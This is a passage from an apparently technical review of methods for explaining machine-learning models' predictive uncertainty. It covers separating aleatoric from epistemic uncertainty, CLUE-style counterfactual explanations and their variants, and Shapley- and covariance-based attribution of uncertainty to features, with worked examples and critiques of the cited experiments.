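Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is expected. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that noisier cases tend to be rarer in the training data, so both uncertainties really are higher for them, but it also says that this correlation should be low. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), epistemic uncertainty can vanish in large models, leaving a total that mostly follows aleatoric uncertainty.

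Correlated estimates make separate slopes redundant. If the epistemic estimate were exactly a function $g$ of the aleatoric one, the chain rule would give

$$\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{epi}}}{\partial x_j} = g'(\sigma_{\text{ale}})\,\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{ale}}}{\partial x_j},$$

and at any given input both sets of slopes would rank the features identically. That clearly didn't happen in Depeweg's artificial problem, where $x_1$ dominated one ranking and $x_2$ the other. A user can run the same check on a new model: if the rankings always agree, the split adds nothing.

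#### Evidence that separation is possible

In small problems, better inference helps separate uncertainty caused by overlapping classes from uncertainty caused by missing data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared several methods on a toy classification task, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated the two most clearly. This method samples plausible weights more faithfully than the usual approximations, but requires a lot of computation for large networks.

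Other papers change the model. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two estimates on three regression datasets, compared with two standard ways of training a network to predict a variance. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parameters for the two estimates and trains the aleatoric one to match an external measure of ambiguity. In one series of runs, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.21.

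A low correlation between the two estimates doesn't show that either is right, since two columns of random numbers are also uncorrelated. In the same series, the epistemic estimate's correlation with the model's errors was at most 0.03. The aleatoric estimate did better, correlating at about 0.35 with the ambiguity measure.

A more direct test compares the estimates with known answers. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes for them, so they could compute which functions remain plausible given the data. They define the true epistemic uncertainty as the variance of these functions plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction. Suppose an ensemble predicts 1, 2 and 3, as before, and the plausible functions have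 the same variance of 0.67 but an average of 4. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic variance is 0.67, while the true value is 0.67 + (4 − 2)² = 4.67.

Most of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested tracked the spread more closely than the full quantity, and so missed the model's bias. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument. But the choice of method evidently matters, since spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes and variational latent Gaussian processes came closest to the true values.

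These tests check only the size of the uncertainty at each input. Higgs and colleagues showed that forecasts of a chaotic system can have accurate values but inaccurate slopes, so the slopes of uncertainty need a separate test. An artificial problem such as Depeweg's would allow one, because the true slope of the noise is known at every input.

Until such tests exist, the slope of the total uncertainty is safer to use than the slopes of its parts. When a network counts its own error as noise, the split is wrong, but the total can still be right, at least where there are enough data to reveal the error. R-sens uses only the total, so a wrong split doesn't affect it. Where data are scarce, a shared error may not show up in either part, and then both methods will treat a wrong prediction as certain.

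## What change to an input would make the model more certain?

Like the noise in Depeweg's artificial problem, a classifier's entropy has a slope of zero at its peak. Suppose that a classifier has a single feature $x$ and gives the first of two classes a probability of $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. In bits, the entropy $H$ of the prediction has the slope

$$\frac{dH}{dx} = -\frac{x\,\sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)}{\ln 2}.$$

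At $x = 0$ the probability is 50% and the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy's slope there is zero, so the feature gets no importance, even though moving to $x = 2$ raises the probability to 88% and cuts the entropy to about 0.53 bits. Slopes near the maximum are also misleading. Extrapolating from the slope at $x = 0.1$ gives a fall of 0.07 bits by $x = 2$, while the actual fall is 0.47 bits.

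One can also search for a similar input about which the model is certain and compare it with the original, instead of measuring a slope. Researchers call such a hypothetical input a counterfactual. The search here aims to reduce the uncertainty, whereas most counterfactual methods aim to change the prediction.

### Searching among realistic inputs

If the search can change the raw features freely, it can find inputs that make no sense. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) took an image of a handwritten digit that a Bayesian network was uncertain about, and moved all the pixels one step in the direction that lowers entropy fastest. The entropy fell, but the new image looked noisy and had changes to pixels that are black in every image of the dataset, so it didn't show what was unclear about the digit.

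Their own method, CLUE (short for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), keeps the search realistic with the help of a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained on the same kind of data as the classifier. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder turns a code back into an input. For the digits, 784 pixels become a code of 20 numbers. Most codes near those of real inputs decode to something plausible, so CLUE changes the code rather than the pixels. For an original input $x_0$, it looks for the code $z$ that minimises

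$$L(z) = H\big(G(z)\big) + \lambda\,\|G(z) - x_0\|_1,$$

where $G$ is the decoder, $H$ is the predictive uncertainty, and the last term adds up the absolute changes in all the features. The search goes as follows:

1. Encode $x_0$ to get a starting code.
2. Decode the current code and run the Bayesian network on the result to find its uncertainty.
3. Add the distance from $x_0$, multiplied by $\lambda$.
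4. Back-propagate through the network and the decoder to find how the total depends on the code, and adjust the code to lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the total stops improving, at most 35 times, and decode the final code.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how large a change is worthwhile. In the one-feature example, which needs no decoder, setting $x_0 = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ puts the best counterfactual at about 2.96. The entropy there is 0.28, and the total has fallen from 1 to 0.88. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the distance penalty for any change outweighs the reduction in entropy, so the best counterfactual is the original input.

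CLUE still follows slopes, so it can get stuck. With $x_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, moving to 2.96 would lower the total from 0.96 to 0.78. But at the start, the entropy falls by only 0.17 per unit, less than the penalty of 0.2, so the search doesn't move. Antorán and colleagues suspect something similar happens with digits, and welcome it because CLUE then leaves most features unchanged. In rare cases, though, CLUE failed to reduce the uncertainty significantly, which they attribute to an unlucky starting code.

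The explanation is the difference between the counterfactual and the original input. For tables, Antorán and colleagues express each change in percentiles of the training data and show a continuous feature only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points. For images, they square each pixel's change and keep its sign, so a change of 0.9 appears 81 times as strong as a change of 0.1. Both rules hide small changes that come from imperfect decoding. The explanation can also point to something missing, such as a stroke that would make an ambiguous digit clear. SHAP with a black baseline can't do this, because it gives every black pixel a score of zero.

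### The human study

Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people anticipate when a model will be uncertain. The participants were graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four versions of a survey. In every question, they saw a case the model was uncertain about and a similar one labelled "certain", and had to say whether the model would be certain about a third case. Nine questions were about law students' academic performance (the LSAT dataset, with four features) and nine were about whether defendants would reoffend (COMPAS, with seven).

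The versions differed only in where the "certain" example came from. In one version, it was CLUE's counterfactual. In the others, it was a real case that another person had matched to the uncertain one, a random real case, or the result of moving the uncertain case one step along the gradient of its uncertainty. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Source of the "certain" example | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
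|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from cases where the model was certain. Participants in the other groups answered "uncertain" to most questions, probably because the third case usually resembled the uncertain example. Judging by the percentages, the model was certain in 10 of the 18 questions, so someone who always answered "certain" would have scored 56%, more than the group that saw gradient steps.

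Another experiment suggests why the gradient steps did so badly. On real LSAT cases, they lowered the uncertainty by only 0.003 on average, while CLUE lowered it by 0.092. On COMPAS, they lowered it by 0.265, far more than CLUE's 0.014, but ended up about 8 units from the nearest training case, compared with 0.07 for CLUE. If the steps in the survey were similar, the "certain" examples participants saw were either hardly more certain than the original or unlike any real defendant.

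The study is therefore good evidence against using a gradient step as an example for people to learn from. It is weaker evidence against uncertainty sensitivity in general, because participants never saw a list of slopes like the one Depeweg's method produces. Such a list might help people more or confuse them in a different way.

Participants shown CLUE examples averaged almost four more correct answers than those shown random examples, which is a large gap. But each participant answered 18 questions, so the 180 answers in a group are not independent. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the assumptions of their significance tests, but they consider the p-values low enough that it is not a concern. More importantly, being able to predict whether a model will be certain doesn't mean that someone will make a better decision about a loan or a defendant. Machine-learning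 students may also interpret such examples differently from the loan officers or judges who would use them.

Antorán and colleagues ran a smaller study on images with a known cause of uncertainty. They picked 40 sevens with a dash through the stem and the 12 closest matches to each, and removed all 520 images from the training data. They did the same for fours with a closed top, and the model became uncertain about both shapes. Five students who saw only labelled examples predicted the model's uncertainty correctly in 67% of cases, and five others who also saw CLUE's explanations did so in 88%. Because the first group saw no explanation, the study can't show whether CLUE is better than a simpler explanation.

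An automatic comparison was less favourable to CLUE. Antorán and colleagues trained a generator on each of five real datasets and used it to produce artificial cases whose true uncertainty they could calculate. They then scored each method by how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. CLUE beat the gradient step in seven of ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in two, with both losses on tables with no more than 11 features. A third method, which replaces a subset of the features with values from a generator, came first outright in four comparisons, as often as CLUE did. On small tables, CLUE's more elaborate search doesn't always give better results, whereas on the digits it clearly beat both alternatives.

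### Several answers to the same question

At $x = 0$ in the one-feature example, moving to 2 and moving to −2 reduce the entropy equally, so no single counterfactual is the right one. The same problem arises with real data. In one COMPAS case, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with one earlier conviction and a current felony charge. It became certain when CLUE changed the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction, but also when CLUE instead made her a man aged between 25 and 45. Someone who saw only one of these answers would get a narrow idea of why the model was uncertain. The second answer is useless as advice, though it may help a developer find where the model lacks data.

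Antorán and colleagues get different answers by adding a little noise to the starting code and running CLUE again. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) limits the search to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code. It starts from many points inside the ball, and whenever a step leaves the ball, it moves the code back to the nearest point on the surface. It keeps every result whose uncertainty is below a threshold.

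In an experiment on the eight most uncertain digits in a test set, searches with a small radius $\delta$ usually found counterfactuals of only one class. A larger radius gave more classes and lower uncertainty, but the images were further from the original. For small $\delta$, nearly all the counterfactuals lay on the surface of the ball, which means the uncertainty was still falling when the search reached the boundary. In those cases the result depends heavily on the radius, so it is worth reporting results for several radii.

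Many of the answers from δ-CLUE are near-duplicates. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore search for a whole set at once and reward diversity directly, in a variant called ∇-CLUE. Their measure of diversity is the determinant of a table with entries $1/(1+d_{ij})$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between answers $i$ and $j$. For two answers at distance $d$ it is

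$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical answers, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 for very different ones. In tests on digits and credit data, a higher weight on this term improved almost every other measure of diversity too, while the average uncertainty rose only slightly.

The same paper introduces a faster variant, GLAM-CLUE, which learns one shift in code for a whole group, such as from uncertain fours to certain fours. To explain a new four, it adds the shift and decodes the result. This took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. Learning the shift took 17.6 seconds, so GLAM-CLUE takes less time overall once there are four digits to explain, although the best versions also need CLUE's outputs to learn from. Because every four gets the same shift, the explanation describes what uncertain fours tend to lack and can miss what is odd about a particular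 one. Ley and colleagues didn't test any of these variants on people.

### When the generator or the class changes the answer

The autoencoder may change the input before the search begins. A small autoencoder reproduces typical digits well but smooths away unusual details, which may be what made the classifier uncertain. Suppose the original has an entropy of 1.5, its reconstruction 0.6 and the final counterfactual 0.4. The search then accounts for only 0.2 of the total drop of 1.1, and most of the highlighted pixels may be ones that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. Antorán and colleagues observed this effect with low-capacity autoencoders. With larger ones, the reconstruction kept more of the original uncertainty, and the counterfactuals needed smaller changes to reach the same entropy. A simple check before trusting the explanation is to compare the uncertainty of the input with that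 of its reconstruction.

Newer generators such as diffusion models can produce more realistic images. Diffusion models build an image by removing noise step by step, and according to *FiRe* (2026), methods that use them can be slow because the classifier needs a clean image at each step. These methods are also designed to change the predicted class, so they would need adapting before they could explain uncertainty.

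CLUE has the opposite problem. It may change the class unintentionally, because entropy doesn't depend on which class is likely. For an applicant with a 50% risk of default, lowering the risk to 12% and raising it to 88% make the model equally certain, but she wouldn't want the higher risk. When the inputs were uncertain fours, the classifier still labelled 87% of CLUE's counterfactuals as fours, compared with 98% for GLAM-CLUE, which targets certain fours.

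CLUE can include a penalty for changing the predicted probabilities, though Antorán and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. A heavier penalty led to fewer changes of class but generally removed less uncertainty. On the digits, with a moderate penalty, the predicted classes of the counterfactuals unexpectedly matched the true labels more often than the original predictions did. This suggests that a change of class is sometimes a correction. If the classifier mistakes a badly written four for a nine, the clear version of the digit should be a four. The true label of a new case is unknown, so the safest course is to show the clearest nearby example of each plausible class.

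### Using the two kinds of uncertainty separately

Reducing total uncertainty can mean moving away from a region where the classes overlap or moving towards one with more training data. Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use the classifier's own uncertainty to keep counterfactuals realistic, which removes the need for a separate generator. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give each kind of uncertainty its own term. For a target class $c$, one version of their method maximises

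$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda_1 e^{E(x)} & \text{if } p(c \mid x) < 0.5,\\[4pt] \log p(c \mid x) - \lambda_1 e^{E(x)} - \lambda_2\big(e^{A(x)} + \|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$E$ and $A$ are the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, summed over random inputs close to $x$, so the search favours the middle of a low-uncertainty region over its edge. The aleatoric term applies only once the target class is the more likely one. Applying it earlier could block the search, because the path from one class to another usually crosses the region where they overlap.

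This method normally changes the outcome, because the user chooses a different class as the target. The formula also allows the user to choose the class that the model already predicts. The method would then search for a clearer case of that class and avoid CLUE's accidental switches to another class, but Sokol and colleagues did not test this.

They compared their method with CLUE and three others on nine tabular datasets, using an ensemble of 20 networks. The version above gave the most consistent counterfactuals for similar inputs and was competitive on most other measures. CLUE failed to find a counterfactual on some of the datasets, but it doesn't aim at a particular class, so this is weak evidence of how well it explains uncertainty. The aleatoric term should make a counterfactual easy to distinguish from cases of other classes, yet criteria based only on epistemic uncertainty did slightly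 better at this. The two estimates may be less distinct than the formula implies, which fits the earlier evidence that they are hard to separate.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use the two estimates to decide which explanation to show. If the epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the explanation and report that the model lacks data. Otherwise they show a counterfactual when the aleatoric uncertainty is high and SHAP scores when it is low. They reason that where classes overlap, there is always a case of another class nearby, and in their experiments counterfactuals were closer when aleatoric uncertainty was higher. Their counterfactual is the nearest training case with a different label, so it is always realistic, but it may be just as ambiguous as the original. It can show an applicant how close she is to the boundary,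 but it may not show her what change would make the model more certain.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that SHAP scores were less stable where epistemic uncertainty was high, which gives some support for withholding explanations in those cases. Antorán and colleagues also distrust ordinary explanations of uncertain predictions, but they would show a CLUE instead. A CLUE seems more useful when the epistemic uncertainty comes from one identifiable unusual feature, like the dash through a seven, than when the whole input is unfamiliar and the nearest realistic case has little in common with it.

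Counterfactuals also depend on which plausible model one uses. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) addresses this for changes of outcome by requiring the new outcome to hold across an approximation of the set of near-optimal models. A fully Bayesian method would instead draw many plausible models and sample counterfactuals for each. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes such a procedure but considers it to require too much computation to be practical yet. The CLUE method averages over plausible networks when it measures uncertainty, but it returns a single input and does not indicate how far that input would move if the network were trained again.

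## Can uncertainty be divided among the features?

An uncertainty attribution gives each feature a score, whereas CLUE searches for a more certain input. The score is meant to measure the feature's contribution to the predictive uncertainty compared with a baseline, and it can be informative where the slope of the uncertainty is uninformative. In Depeweg's artificial problem, the slope of the noise is zero at $x_2 = 0$, where the noise is greatest. The noise variance is 9 there but only 0.05 at $x_2 = 3$, so an attribution that uses 3 as the baseline assigns the whole difference of 8.95 to $x_2$.

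### Entropy as the payoff

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) keeps SHAP's averaging over feature orders but replaces the model's output with a measure of information. Its motivating example is an outcome $Y$ with mean $x_1$ and standard deviation $x_2$. SHAP attributes the predicted mean entirely to $x_1$, although $x_2$ determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

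Suppose we know only the features in a set $S$, with values $x_S$. Watson and colleagues compare several payoffs for $S$, including

$$v_{H}(S) = H(Y \mid x_S), \qquad v_{H^*}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{KL}(S) = -D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big).$$

The entropy payoff $v_H$ is the uncertainty about the outcome when only $x_S$ is known. The average-entropy payoff $v_{H^*}$ is the model's entropy averaged over values filled in for the unknown features. The divergence payoff $v_{KL}$ measures how far the prediction based on $x_S$ is from the prediction based on all features. For each payoff, the feature scores add up to its value with all features known minus its value with none known.

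A model with one feature shows the difference. Suppose 80% of applicants have a guarantor and repay with probability 75%, while the rest repay with probability 50%. (The probabilities come from an example in the appendix of Watson and colleagues.) Overall, 70% repay. The table gives the entropy and the feature's score in bits.

| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.81 | 1.00 |
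| Score with $v_H$ | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Score with $v_{H^*}$ | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Score with $v_{KL}$ | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The baseline for $v_H$ is 0.88 bits, the entropy for someone who knows nothing about the applicant. For $v_{H^*}$, it is 0.85 bits, the average entropy of the model's predictions. The divergence doesn't really measure uncertainty. For example, if a feature moves the probability of repayment from 30% to 70%, the entropy stays at 0.88 bits, but the divergence score is 0.49.

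Watson and colleagues prove that with $v_H$ or $v_{KL}$, a feature adds nothing to the features in $S$ at every input if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature given those in $S$. This isn't true of $v_{H^*}$. In their motivating example, $x_1$ gets a score of zero because it never affects the outcome's spread, although the outcome depends on it.

They still use $v_{H^*}$ in their experiments because they want to explain entropy rather than information. $v_{H^*}$ is also much easier to compute, since it needs only a function $h(x)$ that returns the model's uncertainty at a complete input. In practice, the method amounts to running SHAP on $h$, which can be the total, epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, so it has SHAP's computational burden.

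In one test of covariate shift, a change in the input distribution after training, they trained boosted decision trees on four public datasets and added a little noise to one random feature of the test cases. The altered feature then received large positive or negative scores. They show this in plots but give no detection rate, so it is hard to tell how often the method would identify the altered feature in individual cases.

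A test with known noise sources gives firmer evidence. Watson and colleagues simulated an outcome whose variance depended on five features and whose mean depended on five others. They fitted one model to the outcome and a second to the logarithm of the first model's squared errors, then ran SHAP on both. For the second model, 90% of a feature's scores fell within a range at least 0.5 wide for every feature that affected the variance, and at most 0.18 wide for the others. They also deleted half of the data at random and ranked the features by the size of their scores. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was then 0.68.

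### Forecasts with several outputs

A forecast for several hours has an uncertainty for each hour, but also a dependence between hours. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend the average-entropy payoff to this case. Take a forecast of electricity demand for two hours, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The joint entropy splits by the chain rule:

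$$H(Y_1, Y_2 \mid x) = H(Y_1 \mid x) + H(Y_2 \mid Y_1, x).$$

One can attribute each hour's separate entropy, the entropy each hour adds once the earlier hours are known, or the joint entropy of all the hours. Shapley values are linear in the payoff, so a feature's scores for the added entropies sum to its score for the joint entropy. The sum of its scores for the separate entropies, minus its score for the joint entropy, measures its effect on the dependence between hours.

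Suppose both hours have a Gaussian forecast with variance 1, and a feature controls only their correlation $\rho$. The joint entropy contains the term $\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.92 lowers the joint entropy by 0.94 nats. The entropy of each hour doesn't change, so separate attributions give the feature a score of zero. Koenen and colleagues confirm this in a simulation with four outputs, where a feature that affected only the correlation scored zero in every separate attribution but had the largest negative score for the added entropies.

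A feature whose score shows a reduction in joint entropy can still increase uncertainty about the total. In the two-hour example, the variance of total demand rises from 2 to 3.84 as the correlation rises, because the hours now tend to deviate in the same direction. Someone who has to buy enough electricity for both hours therefore faces more uncertainty.

Estimating the joint entropy is also difficult when a model provides only random samples. Koenen and colleagues compared two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos. Dependence between outputs had a larger share in the attributions for Chronos than for DeepAR. This difference seems real, but its size is uncertain because two ways of estimating the entropy gave substantially different shares for Chronos.

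### Explaining a variance output

Some networks return the variance directly, which makes attribution simpler. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give a network two outputs, a mean $\hat\mu(x)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(x)$, and train it to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(\log \hat\sigma^2(x_i) + \frac{(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i))^2}{\hat\sigma^2(x_i)}\right).$$

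The fraction penalises a small predicted variance where errors are large, and the logarithm penalises a large variance everywhere. Training on this loss can be unstable, so they first train the mean on squared error alone. An existing network needs only one more output unit and some further training to predict the variance. They then apply an ordinary attribution method to $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ as if it were the prediction.

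The variance output is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but Jiménez and colleagues showed that it can also include the model's own error. A feature can therefore get a high score solely because of that error.

For their main test, Iversen and colleagues simulated 41,500 cases with 75 features. Five features determined the noise, and the other 70 determined the mean. In the simple version, the standard deviation of the noise was the absolute sum of the five features; the complex version also included their squares and products. The table shows how many of the five highest-scoring features were noise features, and the noise features' share of the total score, averaged over the test cases. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network and divides each unit's score among its inputs according to how much each input contributed.

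| Method | Top five, simple | Top five, complex | Share of score, simple | Share of score, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance | 85% | 70% | 75% | 44% |
| Integrated gradients on the variance | 75% | 38% | 50% | 25% |
| LRP on the variance | 75% | 41% | 49% | 26% |
| Watson's method | 59% | 49% | 31% | 26% |
| CLUE | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Guessing would give 7%, so CLUE's changes carried no information about the noise features in individual cases. But CLUE may find little to change when the model is already certain about an input. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the scores over the 200 most uncertain cases before ranking the features, CLUE identified nearly all five noise features. Watson's method is also hard to compare with the others, because it explained boosted trees while they explained a neural network.

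In the complex version, even the best method gave the noise features less than half of the total score. An explanation of one prediction can therefore be quite unreliable even if the average over many cases is correct.

Another problem with real data is that the model may not have learned the noise at all. Iversen and colleagues added random noise to the three features with the highest average scores and checked whether the predicted variance still correlated with the squared errors. On an aircraft-control dataset of 13,750 cases, the correlation fell by 0.17 for features chosen by SHAP and by 0.03 for those chosen by CLUE. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, it hardly changed for any method.

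The best attribution method also depended on the data. In another experiment, each image contained a white digit that set the mean of the outcome and a grey digit that set its standard deviation. LRP concentrated most on the grey digit, as it should, but integrated gradients attributed similar amounts of uncertainty to both digits.

### Disagreement as a covariance

A variance output doesn't show how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, divide this disagreement by comparing the members' attributions. Let member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ models predict $y_m$ and give feature $i$ an attribution $\phi_i^{(m)}$. Suppose that each member's attributions sum to its output minus a constant $c$, which is the same for all members:

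$$\sum_i \phi_i^{(m)} = y_m - c.$$

Averaging this equation over the members and subtracting the result removes the constant:

$$y_m - \bar y = \sum_i \big(\phi_i^{(m)} - \bar\phi_i\big).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The left side becomes the variance of the predictions, and the square of the sum becomes a sum over all pairs of features:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\phi_i^{(m)} - \bar\phi_i\big)\big(\phi_j^{(m)} - \bar\phi_j\big).$$

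The entries of the covariance matrix of the attributions add up to the variance of the output. A diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ measures how much the attribution to feature $i$ varies across the members. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the variations in two features' attributions tend to reinforce each other and negative if they tend to cancel.

Most users want one score per feature rather than a matrix. Bley and colleagues consider keeping only the diagonal, or adding up each row, which splits every interaction equally between its two features. The results can differ completely. Suppose two members have the attributions $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with $c = 0$. Both predict 2, so the variance is zero. The average attributions are 2 and 0, and the covariance matrix is

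$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal scores are both 1, although there is no uncertainty to divide. The row sums are both correctly 0 because they include the off-diagonal entries, which cancel the diagonal scores.

Acting on the diagonal scores could even increase the uncertainty. If the members are linear models with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, both predict 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Setting the first feature to zero changes the predictions to 1 and −1, which raises the variance from 0 to 1, even though the diagonal score suggests that the feature was a source of uncertainty. The diagonal does show that the members reach the same prediction in different ways, so their agreement may not hold if the input changes. The diagonal is the variance of the explanation across the ensemble, which other researchers use to measure explanation uncertainty.

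Row sums are not always new either. With gradient × input as the attribution method, the row sum for feature $i$ is

$$x_i\,\mathrm{Cov}_m\!\left[\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i},\, y_m\right] = \frac{x_i}{2}\,\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the predictions. This is half of what we get by applying gradient × input directly to the variance, so the two methods rank the features identically.

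#### Removing the features with the highest scores

Bley and colleagues tested the scores on seven regression datasets. In each, they took the 100 test cases with the highest uncertainty, removed features from highest score to lowest, and tracked the variance of the ensemble. They replaced each removed value with a random one that was plausible given the remaining features. A good ranking should make the variance fall quickly, so a smaller area under the variance curve is better. The table shows averages over the datasets for an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and for one network with dropout, which randomly switches off units to imitate an ensemble.

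| Method | Ten networks | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| LRP, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP on the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Gradient × input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Gradient × input on the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Sampled SHAP on the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients on the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
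| Slope of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal of the LRP covariance had the best average in both settings. But with ten networks, switching from gradient × input to LRP improved the result more than introducing the covariance did. Two versions of gradient × input should rank features identically, yet their results differ by up to 0.005, presumably because the replacement values are random. Gaps of that size therefore mean little. The slope did worst, but it describes the effect of small changes, and this test removes features altogether.

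The diagonal beat the row sums, which is surprising given the example above. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are informative only near the original input and become misleading as more features are removed. The choice of test cases may also have helped the diagonal. The test used the 100 most uncertain cases, where disagreements can't cancel completely, so it left out the situation where the diagonal is most misleading.

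In a second experiment, Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, using training data with no pictures of people in eyeglasses. When they added the missing pictures, accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%, and the share of uncertainty attributed to eyeglasses fell. They found the same pattern for hats. A developer might use the method this way to decide what data to collect, but the researchers had selected the 100 pictures whose uncertainty fell the most.

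The off-diagonal entries can also be useful. In forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, they pointed to a combination of high renewable production and low demand around midnight. Bley and colleagues therefore checked the difference between demand and renewable production over the whole month and found that uncertainty was higher when this difference was low.

### Testing the tests

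The studies so far measured success in different ways. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applied eight metrics to the diagonal version of the covariance method. The experiments used a wine dataset with 11 features and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They estimated uncertainty with dropout and with dropconnect, which switches off weights instead of units.

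Two of the metrics measure a new property called conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty propagates to the attributions. For example, if we make a feature more uncertain on purpose, its score should rise. To test this in the wine data, the researchers moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and computed its relative rank improvement, which is the old rank minus the new rank, divided by the old rank. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores 0.75.

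The other conveyance metric compares the scores with a linear approximation. Suppose dropout switches off each unit with probability $p$. If $a_k$ is the output of unit $k$ and $J_{ik}$ is the slope of feature $i$'s attribution with respect to it, switching off the unit changes the attribution by about $-J_{ik}a_k$. The units switch off independently, so the variance of the attribution is approximately

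$$p(1-p)\sum_k J_{ik}^2\,a_k^2.$$

The remaining metrics check whether the scores are concentrated on a few features (complexity), whether they stay the same with a different random seed (repeatability), whether removing the top features lowers the uncertainty, and whether similar inputs get similar scores (input stability). Repeatability and the comparison with the approximation are each measured with cosine similarity, which compares the scores themselves, and with rank correlation, which compares their order. The table shows the results for the wine data with dropout.

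| Metric | Better | LRP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | lower | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Repeatability, cosine | higher | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Repeatability, rank | higher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Feature removal | lower | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Input stability | lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
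| Rank improvement | higher | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Match with approximation, cosine | higher | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Match with approximation, rank | higher | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

LRP and the gradient-based methods clearly do best on repeatability and conveyance. Sampled SHAP's feature rankings changed almost at random from one seed to the next, because its estimates contain sampling error that the covariance method counts as disagreement between members. The result therefore doesn't contradict Iversen and colleagues, who got their best results from SHAP on a single variance output. Using the same random samples for every member would probably reduce the problem.

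More troublingly, the feature-removal test barely separates the methods. A nearly random ranking scored 1.22 and a highly repeatable one scored 1.12. Schiller and colleagues note that removing a feature can push the input outside the training data and so create new uncertainty. This casts some doubt on the test Bley and colleagues relied on, although they chose replacement values that fit the remaining features.

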